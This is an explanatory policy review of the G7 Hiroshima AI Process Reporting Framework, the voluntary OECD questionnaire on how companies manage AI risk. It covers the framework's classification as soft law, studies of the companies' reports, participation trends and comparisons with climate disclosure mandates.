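# The Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework as soft-law AI governance: what scholars and think tanks find

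## What the Reporting Framework is and in what sense it is soft law

The Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework is a voluntary questionnaire in which organisations that build or use advanced AI systems publicly describe how they manage the risks of those systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs it at the request of the G7, and the questions follow a Code of Conduct that the G7 issued in October 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is the first international framework for voluntary public reporting of this kind.

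No law requires companies to take part, and the OECD does not check whether their answers are true. Governance scholars classify such instruments as soft law, meaning rules and commitments that set expectations but are not legally enforceable. How well the label fits depends on the details of the Code and the reporting procedure.

### From the Hiroshima summit to the launch

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) started as a short passage in the G7's *Joint Statement* (2023), the communiqué of the leaders' summit in Hiroshima, dated 20 May 2023. The leaders asked their ministers to discuss generative AI by the end of the year, with help from the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental group that has since become part of the OECD. The leaders suggested topics, including governance, copyright and transparency, but left the outcome open.

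A code followed a little over five months later. On 30 October 2023 the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed a set of Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct, and called on organisations developing advanced AI to commit to the Code. The full text, in AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023), an archived copy, contains 11 actions. Developers should:

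1. identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across a system's life;
2. look for vulnerabilities and misuse after release;
3. publish what their systems can and cannot do;
4. share information about incidents;
5. adopt and disclose risk management policies;
6. invest in security;
7. develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks;
8. prioritise research on safety and societal risks;
9. prioritise systems that address problems such as climate change and health;
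10. support international technical standards;
11. protect personal data and intellectual property.

The G7 intended companies to follow these actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". It also promised to propose tools for monitoring whether companies did so. In December the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) included that promise in a work plan. They also grouped the Code with the Guiding Principles, an OECD report on generative AI and some joint projects as a "Comprehensive Policy Framework".

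At this point the Code had no means of showing who followed it. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), issued on 15 March 2024 and usually called the Trento Declaration, gave the OECD a supporting role in building one. According to an annex, the purposes were to foster accountability and to understand "the impact and effectiveness of the Code of Conduct". The second purpose is hard to achieve with a questionnaire, because learning whether a code is effective takes evidence of what companies do, and companies' own accounts supply that only in part.

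The OECD (2024) then drafted questions on the 11 actions, with input from leading AI developers, and tested them over the summer. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, according to the Italian G7 presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They included developers of advanced systems, universities and firms that audit AI. The overview gives 9 July as the pilot's start date, while the G7 ministers' joint statement of October 2024, *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024), gives 19 July. The presidency listed the remaining work, which included checking the draft against other reporting schemes to avoid duplication, shortening the text, designing an online form and creating a brand by which the public could recognise participants.

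The OECD (2025) launched the finished questionnaire, version 1, on 7 February 2025, with a first deadline of 15 April and rolling submissions after that. Thirteen companies had already pledged to report, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese firms. In its announcement, the OECD promised "comparable information" on how companies manage AI risks. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) replaced version 1 with a shorter version 2.0 aimed especially at small and medium-sized enterprises.

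### How reporting works

Under the OECD's version 1 rules, an organisation of any size or technical capability can file a report if its home jurisdiction is a member of the OECD or GPAI, or adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, a set of principles from 2019. The Code addresses developers of "the most advanced AI systems", but reporting has been open to a much wider range of organisations from the start. A preparatory school in Korea, for example, filed a report ten days before OpenAI did.

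Version 1 has 39 questions in seven sections, by the count of Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, one of them a former US ambassador to the OECD. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, summarised the contents at launch along these lines:

| Section | Matters covered |
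|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | How the organisation classifies, tests for and evaluates risks |
| Risk management and information security | Data quality, privacy, intellectual property, security practices specific to AI |
| Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | Published reports and technical documentation |
| Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | Internal governance, staff training, response to incidents |
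| Content authentication and provenance mechanisms | Labels, watermarks and notices that tell people they are dealing with AI |
| Research and investment to advance AI safety and mitigate societal risks | Research projects, collaborations and spending |
| Advancing human and global interests | Digital literacy, human-centred AI, beneficial uses |

Some questions are yes-or-no with room for explanation, and others are open-ended. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the seven sections take three to four hours to complete, depending on how quickly an organisation can gather its information.

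A participant has to answer every question and attest that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD Secretariat then checks that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that no question is blank, and that the links work. It may ask for further material in private, but under its rules it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". It publishes each report in full and lists the organisation, with its logo, under the "HAIP Brand". In its current disclaimer, which is worded more strongly, the OECD says that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact the content of submissions" before publication, and that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the Code.

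It is unclear how often organisations must report. At launch the OECD wrote that they were "welcome to update their reports annually", but its FAQ requires annual updates and says the OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page if its report lapses for more than a year. The OECD may also remove an organisation that is in an ineligible jurisdiction, does not answer a request for more information, provides inaccurate information, or acts inconsistently with its own report. In late November 2026 the OECD's archive still carried reports by SoftBank, Preferred Networks and AI21 from spring 2025, with no later reports from them and no indication that the old ones had lapsed, so either the annual rule does not cover the archive or nobody has applied it.

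### Placing the framework on the scale of soft law

Definitions of soft law differ in breadth. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, define it as non-binding norms, codes of conduct, principles, standards or guidelines that lack the enforceable character of hard law. They extend the term to any mechanism that steers AI towards ethically desirable goals, such as insurance requirements. The Code and the Reporting Framework are both clearly soft law under that definition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also classes both as soft law, although its comparison table labels the OECD Recommendation "soft" and the Hiroshima documents "voluntary".

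*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) treats law as a matter of degree along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds an actor. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how far third parties have authority to implement, interpret and apply the rule, and to settle disputes about it. Hard law is high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation. Soft law covers the many weaker combinations, and each dimension can vary independently. Abbott and colleagues mainly had agreements between states in mind, whereas the Hiroshima Code is a text by governments addressed to companies. The classification below is therefore an application of their theory, not their own finding.

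The Code scores close to the minimum on obligation. Abbott and colleagues' scale runs from unconditional duties, through recommendations and guidelines, down to texts that expressly deny any intent to bind. The G7, which cannot legislate for companies, offered the Code as "voluntary guidance", and most of its sentences use "should" or "are encouraged to". Some passages are worded more strongly, such as the one in which organisations "commit to devote attention" to a list of dangers that begins with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the words "as appropriate" follow immediately. Reporting adds some duties, since a participant must attest, answer everything and return each year, but these are conditions for staying on a list, and a company can avoid them by never joining. A report may still have legal effects that come from outside the framework. *Data Governance for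 Generative and Agentic AI* points out that it leaves a record a court can read as evidence of due care.

Precision is also low. At the lowest end of the scale, rules are so vague that nobody can determine whether conduct complies, and several of the Code's 11 actions come near that end, with phrases such as "appropriate measures" and "robust security controls". Other actions are firmer, such as publishing a transparency report for every significant new release, though the Code leaves "significant" undefined. The questionnaire specifies which subjects a company must write about but does little to specify what the company should be doing. Bogen and colleagues note that it sets no page limit or fixed format and lets each organisation decide whether to write about particular models or the whole company. The early reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), an analysis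 of what the world's 100 largest companies disclose, a company could still complete version 2.0 without naming a single AI risk that it faces.

None of this follows from the framework being voluntary. *Unmitigated?* contrasts the questionnaire with the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, which is also voluntary but sets out 72 subcategories of practice that companies could report against. Abbott and colleagues argue that vague wording in international texts is usually deliberate, and that where courts and agencies are weak, it predictably leaves interpretation to the actors the norm is meant to govern. This describes HAIP reporting fairly well, since each company decides what "appropriate" means in its own case and then reports against that interpretation.

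Reporting changes the degree of delegation. The Code alone gives no one authority, but under the Reporting Framework a third party, the OECD, collects and publishes reports, can ask for more and can remove a participant. Abbott and colleagues rank forms of delegated rule-making and implementation on eight steps, from a forum for negotiation up to binding regulations with central enforcement. The Code by itself fits "normative statements", one step from the bottom, and "monitoring and publicity" is two steps higher. HAIP does provide publicity, since reports appear in full under the company's name. It provides little monitoring, because the OECD has ruled out judging substance and any substantive monitoring is left to whoever reads the reports. The framework does not register on the separate scale for settling disputes, because the published rules provide no complaint procedure and no body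 to decide whether a company has honoured the Code.

Abbott and colleagues also classify institutions in a table by their levels of obligation, precision and delegation. The bottom row, which is low on all three, includes the "Group of 7" itself, along with spheres of influence and the balance of power. The Code on its own belongs in that row, which they regard as barely law at all. Reporting moves it slightly towards the row for weak obligation, weak precision and moderate delegation. The examples in that row include the World Bank, but the comparison overstates the OECD's role, because the World Bank can withhold money and the OECD can withhold only a place on a web page. The OECD's rules allow removal for conduct that contradicts a report, but they do not explain who would establish the contradiction. The only other sanctions are what Abbott and colleagues call the "implicit sanctions"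 of publicity, which they say work on states that want to look trustworthy. Companies may well respond in the same way, if somebody reads the reports and can tell a good one from a bad one.

### Why governments choose the soft form, and its usual weakness

Advocates of soft law for AI emphasize its speed most. Wallach and colleagues, drawing on expert workshops held in mid-2023, argue that governments are moving too slowly towards enforceable international rules and that AI governance cannot wait for a treaty. Only one of the five components of their plan for international governance, a body with limited enforcement powers, would need a treaty. The Hiroshima timetable supports their argument about speed, since seven governments and the EU went from a paragraph in a communiqué to an agreed code in under six months.

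Soft texts are also easier to change. The G7 called the Code a "living document", and the OECD rewrote the questionnaire 15 months after launching it without a vote in any parliament. Soft texts are also easier for governments and companies to join. Abbott and colleagues observe that states turn to softer arrangements where norms are contested and where they guard their autonomy. The Code accommodates both conditions by letting each jurisdiction take its own approach to the 11 actions. Bogen and colleagues credit the open format with drawing in organisations of very different sizes and types. The framework's lack of precision is therefore part of the reason it attracts participants, but it also makes their reports hard to compare.

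The standard objection is that nobody enforces it. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that some states dismiss soft law as weak. They would prefer a treaty but argue for starting without one. Bogen and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to the framework, think public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure that companies manage risks thoroughly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who want outside auditing and verification to make up for the limits of voluntary self-governance.

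However, the lack of enforcement proves less than it seems to, because almost no international institution has coercive power behind it. Abbott and colleagues left enforcement out of their definition of legalization for this reason. They also left open whether binding and non-binding agreements lead to different behaviour when no third party has strong authority. If they are right, making the Hiroshima Code compulsory without changing the OECD's role might change rather little. The stronger criticism of the Reporting Framework is that the OECD Secretariat's routine checks would not catch a company that overstates its safeguards, and that such a company stands to lose only a logo on a web page.

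## How publication is supposed to change conduct, and what the reports show

A company risks little by filing a weak report, so publication has to affect its conduct by some means other than the threat of a penalty. Analysts have proposed four ways this could happen. Writing a report makes a company's departments talk to each other and notice gaps. Other companies read the report and copy better practices. Business customers use it to choose suppliers. Policymakers read many reports together and learn which practices are already common. Bogen and colleagues discuss all four, but they want a clearer account of how these steps would lead to safer AI.

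### Who has studied the reports

Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations. Seven were Japanese (KDDI, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, NEC, NTT, Fujitsu and Rakuten) and four were American (Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google). The researchers, from three Japanese universities, interviewed each company for 30 to 45 minutes in April and May 2025, mostly speaking to the people who had drafted its report. Interviewees spoke anonymously and gave their own views, though some shared a session with other companies, which may have made them less frank. The researchers could not interview the other eight organisations, which included Anthropic and every small or medium-sized reporter, so the study covers only large companies.

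The study also involved close contact with people in the HAIP process. In June 2025 the researchers presented their results to most of the interviewees and to Japanese officials, at a meeting opened by Yoichi Iida, the ministry official they describe as a driving force behind HAIP. They then presented the results at an OECD workshop.

Bogen and colleagues used a wider range of evidence. They read the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed designers of the framework, civil society representatives and practitioners at AI companies. The survey used a convenience sample recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group, so its percentages are weak evidence about AI companies in general. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all filed reports, give Brookings unrestricted money, and one of the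 authors, Joshua Meltzer, had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings. Bogen and colleagues also thank Amanda Craig of Microsoft for feedback. A few months earlier, the OECD (2025) had quoted her praise for the framework in a press release.

The remaining analyses come from the OECD, which is assessing its own questionnaire. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025) examines the first 20 reports, and in late 2026 OECD staff published two posts on version 2.0 reports. The OECD works closely with some of the companies it writes about. In February 2026, for example, it co-hosted a discussion in New Delhi with Microsoft, Infosys and Japan's communications ministry, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* event page.

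None of these studies compares reporting companies with similar companies that did not report, or checks what a company did before and after it filed. All the evidence on conduct therefore comes from what companies have written or told interviewers about themselves.

### The evidence for each step

The claim about internal coordination has the most support. Many of Ema and colleagues' interviewees said that compiling the answers made departments work together and built a shared understanding of who was responsible for what. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of its 2025 analysis, similarly describes participants who found unexpected value in clearer roles and better communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications repeats the point on its website, citing the OECD. All three sources rely on the same small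 group of organizations that reported in 2025, so they do not confirm the claim independently.

The effect also seems to vary a lot. Some interviewees had mostly rearranged material that was already public, which takes little coordination. Others had to gather new information, and several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments involved. A company can also get its departments to agree on a description of its practices without changing those practices. Bogen and colleagues came closest to testing for change. Their survey asked reporting organisations whether completing the framework had encouraged changes to internal policies. The options were "yes", "maybe" and "no", but the study does not report how many organisations chose each.

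There is less evidence that companies learn from one another's reports. Some interviewees had read other companies' reports, because they complained to Ema and colleagues about how much the level of detail varied. The OECD thinks preparing a report helps a company measure itself against its peers. But no study names a company that adopted a practice after reading about it in another company's report.

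The evidence about customers comes almost entirely from sellers. Interviewees at companies that sell to other businesses said they wrote with clients' procurement and vendor checks in mind. Salesforce, which has filed twice, presents transparency as a selling point in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. Bogen and colleagues found that deployers, the companies that would be the buyers, remain largely unfamiliar with the framework. About half of their survey respondents had heard of it but did not know it in detail, and these respondents, recruited through AI mailing lists, probably know more about it than the average procurement department. Bogen and colleagues recommend that governments and large deployers consider giving credit for good reports when they award contracts, which suggests that the practice is not yet common.

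The OECD has at least carried out the last step, reading the reports together to find common practice. Most of the first 20 organisations told users when AI was involved, but only larger firms were trying out watermarks, cryptographic signatures and similar tools for tracing AI-generated content. A government considering a watermarking rule could use that. The OECD also found that:

- many organisations used red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses;
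- developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards;
- consumer-facing companies published documentation on their models, while companies selling to businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts;
- organisations worked with academia and government more than with civil society.

These findings come only from organizations that volunteered to report, so they cannot show how common a practice is across the industry. The OECD's claim that transparency "is becoming a norm, not an exception" goes well beyond this evidence.

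### What the first reports contain

The 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues read came from very different organisations, which made different choices about what to cover.

| Feature | The 24 reports |
|---|---|
| Country | Japan 9, United States 7, Canada 2, Germany 2; Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea 1 each |
| Size of organisation | 18 large (250 or more employees), 3 medium (50 to 249), 3 micro (fewer than 10) |
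| Length | 9 to 60 pages; half had 17 pages or fewer |
| Scope | 13 company-wide, 10 a mix of company policy and specific models, 1 mainly about specific models |
| Point of view | 8 developer, 6 deployer, 10 mixed or other |

The length of the reports had little to do with how advanced an organisation's AI was. Microsoft filed 60 pages, Anthropic filed 10, and Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees, filed 9. TELUS Digital filed 43 pages even though it marked several sections "not applicable", saying it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

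The reports differ partly because companies were writing for different readers. Ema and colleagues identified five audiences: international bodies, national policymakers, business and technical partners, the general public, and the company's own staff. A company that wants to influence regulation will explain its governance structure, while one writing for engineers at a client firm will describe its tests. Reports for the public tend to replace technical terms with familiar examples.

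Bogen and colleagues' main criticism is that most answers, even the longer ones, are general and hard to verify. Companies described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results that would let a reader judge whether the work was effective. Most did not clearly separate current practices from pilots and plans. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which take the form "Does your organization do X?". On privacy, for instance, companies tended to answer that they had policies but said little about how they remove personal details from training data or stop a model from revealing what users have typed. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a commentary for the news service MLex, also attributes part of the wide variation between reports to the unstructured form.

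A third of the organisations also relied heavily on links, and some gave a link instead of an answer. When a linked page changes, the report changes with it, and nobody can reconstruct what the company was telling readers a year earlier. Bogen and colleagues observed that some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail in the report and referred readers to their own documents, though they could easily have written more. That is a fair criticism of the reports, but it doesn't show that these companies are secretive, because a developer's own publications on a model may well contain more than its answers to any questionnaire would. Readers still have to find those publications company by company, which is work the framework was supposed to save them.

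### Flexibility against comparability

Reporting organisations disagreed about the open format. Many interviewees in the Tokyo study were unsure what some questions were for, how much detail to give, and whether to write about a model or the whole company. Some suggested a page limit. Others liked the vagueness, because a loose definition of "advanced AI systems" let organisations working with small language models or AI agents take part. One participant wanted wide participation but thought the framework would lose credibility without some consistency.

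The two research teams proposed different remedies. Ema and colleagues advised against varying the questionnaire by audience or purpose, fearing this would make it less flexible and less coherent. They suggested that each organisation name its intended readers at the top of its report, and that the OECD cut overlapping questions. Bogen and colleagues asked for more structure: guidance for each role, a mix of closed and open questions, some quantitative measures, and possibly a minimum that every report should contain. They also recognised that companies might resist, because those with gaps in their safeguards have good reason to prefer reports that outsiders cannot tell apart, even though such reports do little for the reputation of companies with strong safeguards. Participants objected to any ranking of reports out of the same worry.

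The value of comparable reports depends on which of the four steps one expects to work. For internal coordination, a company only has to fill in the form, so an easy questionnaire with many participants is better. Customers and policymakers need to compare organisations, so twenty comparable reports may be more useful to them than sixty that are not. The evidence so far is strongest for internal coordination, which supports keeping the questionnaire flexible. However, the OECD has advertised "comparable information" from the start, which depends on a structured questionnaire.

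In version 2.0, the OECD made the reporting framework more structured and tried to make reporting easier. After a pilot with organisations from seven countries, the OECD (2026) separated the roles of model developer, application developer and deployer, so that each organisation can focus on the questions relevant to it. It also connected the framework to its online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and added questions on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026), several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, so a reader can count how many organisations report a practice and then read how they carry it out.

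The redesigned questionnaire clears up much of the confusion over roles and makes the answers easier to count. It helps less with verification, because a ticked box is as hard to check as a written paragraph and takes less effort to produce. Bogen and colleagues had also suggested a separate, lighter questionnaire for organisations with limited capacity, so that the main one could stay as demanding as before. The OECD instead simplified the main questionnaire for everyone. The redesign also makes it harder to study changes over time. At least 15 organisations have now filed under both versions, but differences between an organisation's two reports may come from the new questions rather than changes in its conduct.

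### What the 2026 reports show about agents

The OECD's late-2026 posts draw on 31 reports submitted between June and September. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, for purposes including customer service, legal research and healthcare. Of those 26:

- 20 (77%) reported specific practices for identifying risks from agents;
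- 16 (62%) described how they deal with agents in managing risk across a system's life;
- 8 (31%) described assessments that go beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach.

The third figure is the most informative. Much of the danger from an agent depends on what it can access. A model that is harmless in a chat window can be risky if it has the password to a company's payment system. Fewer than a third of the organisations with agents described an assessment that takes this into account, though the others may carry out such assessments without having mentioned them. Version 1 could not easily have produced this figure, which gives policymakers a fairly specific gap to ask about.

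One answer quoted in the December post shows how much a reader can learn from a good response. Asked about risks from agents, a firm with fewer than ten employees wrote that it assesses each AI tool for its "agentic surface", which covers the connectors and other tools within reach and "what it could do without human action". A reader can infer that the firm claims to consider each tool's access and autonomy as well as the quality of the model. A potential customer would know to ask next for the assessment of the particular tool that would handle its data.

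The quoted answer leaves out who makes the assessment, how often, and what result would lead the firm to reject a tool. Some of these details may appear elsewhere in the report. But even with a complete answer, a reader would need outside checks to know whether the assessments take place. A reader would also need to know whether the firm already worked this way before it saw the question to judge whether the framework changed its conduct.

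### Pledges, reporters and absentees

Participation has grown from 25 reports in 2025 to 35 in 2026, counting those in the OECD archive on 30 November. More than half of the organisations that reported in 2026 were new, including the Canadian developer Cohere and the Paris transport operator RATP.

Pledges have become a worse guide to who will report. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists the 13 companies that pledged to report at the launch in February 2025. All 13 filed that year, although Amazon's report appeared only at the end of October. When the OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, it announced more than 50 pledges. Of the 55 pledging organisations that can be matched by name, 20 had filed under the new version by 30 November. Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, which all reported in 2025, had pledged again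 but not yet filed. The French developer Mistral AI also pledged but has never filed. Some of the organisations that have not filed may still do so, since the OECD will accept reports for its next analysis until 15 January 2027. At least 14 organisations, including Anthropic and NTT, filed without appearing on the pledge list.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have reported in both years, and Google probably has too. The most notable absentees are Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which have not reported in either year. Meta's absence is odder because it helped develop the questionnaire, as did Mistral. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that developed it had reported by November 2025, so unfamiliarity with the framework cannot fully explain why organisations stay out. No developer based in China appears in the archive either. The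 Friends Group consists of countries beyond the G7 that have declared support for the HAIP. Organisations based in 13 of them, including the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia, cannot report under the eligibility rules that Bogen and colleagues examined.

Organizations that report get modest benefits in return, namely the OECD listing and perhaps some goodwill with regulators. One person Ema and colleagues interviewed thought interest from shareholders and institutional investors would be a strong incentive, but several others said few people inside or outside their companies understood what the framework was for.

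Encouragement from governments may matter more. No French organisation reported in 2025. Ten did in 2026, the most from any country, when France held the G7 presidency and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris. But a presidency is not enough by itself. Italy held it in 2024, while the OECD was developing the questionnaire, and the archive contains no report from an Italian organisation.

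## The comparison with corporate sustainability reporting

Some people who want more from the Reporting Framework cite corporate sustainability reporting as a precedent. It is also called ESG reporting, after the environmental, social and governance matters it covers. Companies began it voluntarily, in whatever form they liked, and governments later made some of it compulsory.

Ema and colleagues argue that ESG investment did much to push companies into social responsibility programmes, so appeals to shareholders and institutional investors could do the same for AI reporting. Their suggestions include letting participants use the HAIP logo under certain conditions, running sessions at investor events, and holding an annual "HAIP Summit" in Hiroshima.

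In *Unmitigated?*, Alexander Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group, argue that companies should report on a standard set of AI risks. They compare AI disclosure today to climate disclosure in its early stages. Others have tried to combine AI and sustainability reporting directly. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) maps AI risks onto existing schemes such as the Carbon Disclosure Project (CDP), which collects companies' voluntary reports on their emissions. *Integrating ESG and AI* (2024) presents a framework for investors to use in assessments, developed after its researchers engaged with 28 companies.

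### The path that climate disclosure took

According to Saeri and colleagues, companies first reported on climate in inconsistent formats and language. Researchers and intermediary organisations collected these reports and worked out what was missing. In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), an industry group set up by the Financial Stability Board, recommended a common structure. Reports became easier to compare, and the recommendations later contributed to international standards. Finally, governments required companies to report, and companies changed their behaviour.

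The evidence for that last step comes from the United Kingdom, and it doesn't fit the sequence very well. The British mandate took effect in October 2013, almost four years before the TCFD published its recommendations. But companies already had an accepted way to count emissions in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which separates those a company produces itself from those that come indirectly from what it buys and sells. The British rules could therefore let companies choose their own method, asking only for "robust and accepted methods". If the UK is the model, an AI reporting mandate may work without a decade of voluntary practice first, as long as it covers something companies know how to measure.

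### What the UK study measured

Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, studied the law that required UK-incorporated listed companies to disclose their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. They traced emissions from individual sites, such as power plants and steel mills, to each site's ultimate owner. They compared sites owned by companies under the mandate with sites owned by listed companies elsewhere in Europe, over ten years around 2013. Companies under the mandate cut emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

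The figures came from the EU's emissions trading system, which requires verification, so the researchers didn't have to trust the companies' own reports. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) found a larger cut of about 16%, but it relied on voluntarily disclosed data and outside estimates, so the 8% figure is probably safer. That figure is still somewhat uncertain, because the same law introduced other environmental and social reporting that may have contributed, and the data cannot rule out that companies moved emissions to sites outside Europe.

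More than two-thirds of the companies under the British mandate already reported voluntarily to CDP, and their site-level emissions were already public, though scattered. The mandate still made a difference, which Downar and colleagues attribute to a "pillory" effect, because a single company total in the annual report is easy to find and embarrassing if it is high. The study therefore measures what a mandate adds where voluntary reporting is already common. It does not estimate what voluntary reporting achieves alone, which matters for HAIP because the framework in its present form looks much more like CDP than like the British law.

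### Mandates in retreat

But some governments have since relaxed their reporting requirements. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive originally applied to large companies that met two of three tests: 250 employees, a €25 million balance sheet or €50 million in turnover. Amendments that the Council approved in February 2026 limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million, according to JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*. The amendments also remove sector standards and widen companies' rights to withhold information, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. Grant Thornton's *EU Council signs off on agreement to simplify sustainability reporting* notes that a review clause allows the scope to be extended again.

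In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved climate disclosure rules in March 2024, but a stay blocked them before they took effect. The SEC proposed rescinding them in June 2026, according to 3BL Media's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules*. California has its own emissions reporting law, SB 253, which had a deadline in August, according to Duman's *SEC Climate Disclosure Rule Heads for Rescission as California's Reporting Deadline Arrives* (2026).

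The British result still holds, but these changes cast doubt on the idea that reporting develops toward a fixed end point. Saeri and colleagues want AI disclosure to vary by sector, as climate standards do, but the EU has just removed sector standards from its sustainability reporting rules. It has also exempted smaller companies, mostly to spare them the work, while the OECD is trying to bring smaller companies into HAIP. That may be feasible with a voluntary form that takes a few hours, but a mandate with detailed requirements would run into the same complaints about cost.

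### What large companies disclose about AI

*Unmitigated?* is also the largest attempt so far at the measuring step. Saeri and colleagues studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They gathered 539 public documents, including annual reports, AI policies and any HAIP reports they could find. A language model coded passages for whether the company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and human reviewers checked every company's result. The researchers then compared the results with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts from an earlier study.

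Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. The risks that companies did acknowledge were mostly familiar.

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies acknowledging it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% |
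| Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
| AI misalignment (systems acting against human goals) | 2% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing at the expense of safety) | 0% |
| Concentration of power | 0% |

The experts rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and concentration of power among the five most severe risks. Across all risks, severity and acknowledgement were not clearly related. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk and two acknowledged misalignment.

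That last figure needs care because the researchers excluded model cards, the technical documents about individual models where developers are likely to discuss misalignment. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because it contains only listed companies. The study measures the risks companies acknowledge, which may differ from the risks they manage. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, and some of MIT FutureTech's other funders are in the sample. The researchers state that none of these funders influenced the analysis.

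The study's criticism of HAIP follows from its finding that 71 of the 100 largest companies described some measure against AI risks but rarely tied a measure to a particular risk, so a reader cannot judge whether the measure is adequate. Version 2.0 would not fix this, because it does not ask which risks an organisation faces or which measure addresses which risk. Saeri and colleagues do credit it with answer options that mention specific risk areas and a question about uses that could pose intolerable risk. Version 1 had much the same gap. Its first question, in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, asks how an organisation defines or classifies risks, so an organisation can answer by describing a classification scheme.

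They propose three layers of reporting instead. Every large company would cover a short common list of risks, then add the risks its sector is vulnerable to and those its role in AI makes it responsible for. A bank would report on AI-enabled cyberattacks because every large company would, on fraud because it is a bank, and on risks from interacting AI systems if it deploys them. This would make reports easier to compare without requiring a school and a model developer to answer the same questions. The OECD could add this approach to its existing role-based structure.

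### Where the analogy is weak

Greenhouse gas emissions are measured in tonnes, but AI risk management has no equivalent unit. Downar and colleagues call greenhouse gases "a relative exception" within ESG reporting. Most ESG topics, such as labour practices, have no accepted measure of improvement, which makes outside verification difficult or practically impossible. AI risk management seems closer to labour practices than to emissions. For example, two companies could both tick "red teaming" even if one spent an afternoon on it and the other spent six months.

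Mine safety, which Downar and colleagues mention in passing, may be a better precedent. A US law required mining companies to include accidents and safety citations in their annual reports, and an earlier study found that safety improved, even though the information was already public. AI incidents can also be counted, at least in principle. But inspectors issue mining citations, and HAIP has no equivalent. A company that looked harder for incidents would report more of them, and so might look worse than a careless one.

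Investor demand is a weaker incentive than the Tokyo proposal assumes. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* attributes the British carbon cuts to pressure from institutional investors, other stakeholders and competitors. For AI, however, an OECD blog post from October 2026, *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, describes growing investor interest but finds no common disclosure framework or comparable indicators for judging which companies manage AI risks well. The OECD had promised comparable information when it launched HAIP 20 months earlier.

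Investors also disagree about whether they want such disclosure. When the SEC moved to drop its climate rules, public pension managers objected that they would lose information they could not always get elsewhere (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). A coalition of state financial officers applauded the move (West Kentucky Star, *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission*). Investors who want change may soon have less leverage, since a further SEC move would make it harder for shareholders to put climate proposals to companies (Attanayake, 2026, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*).

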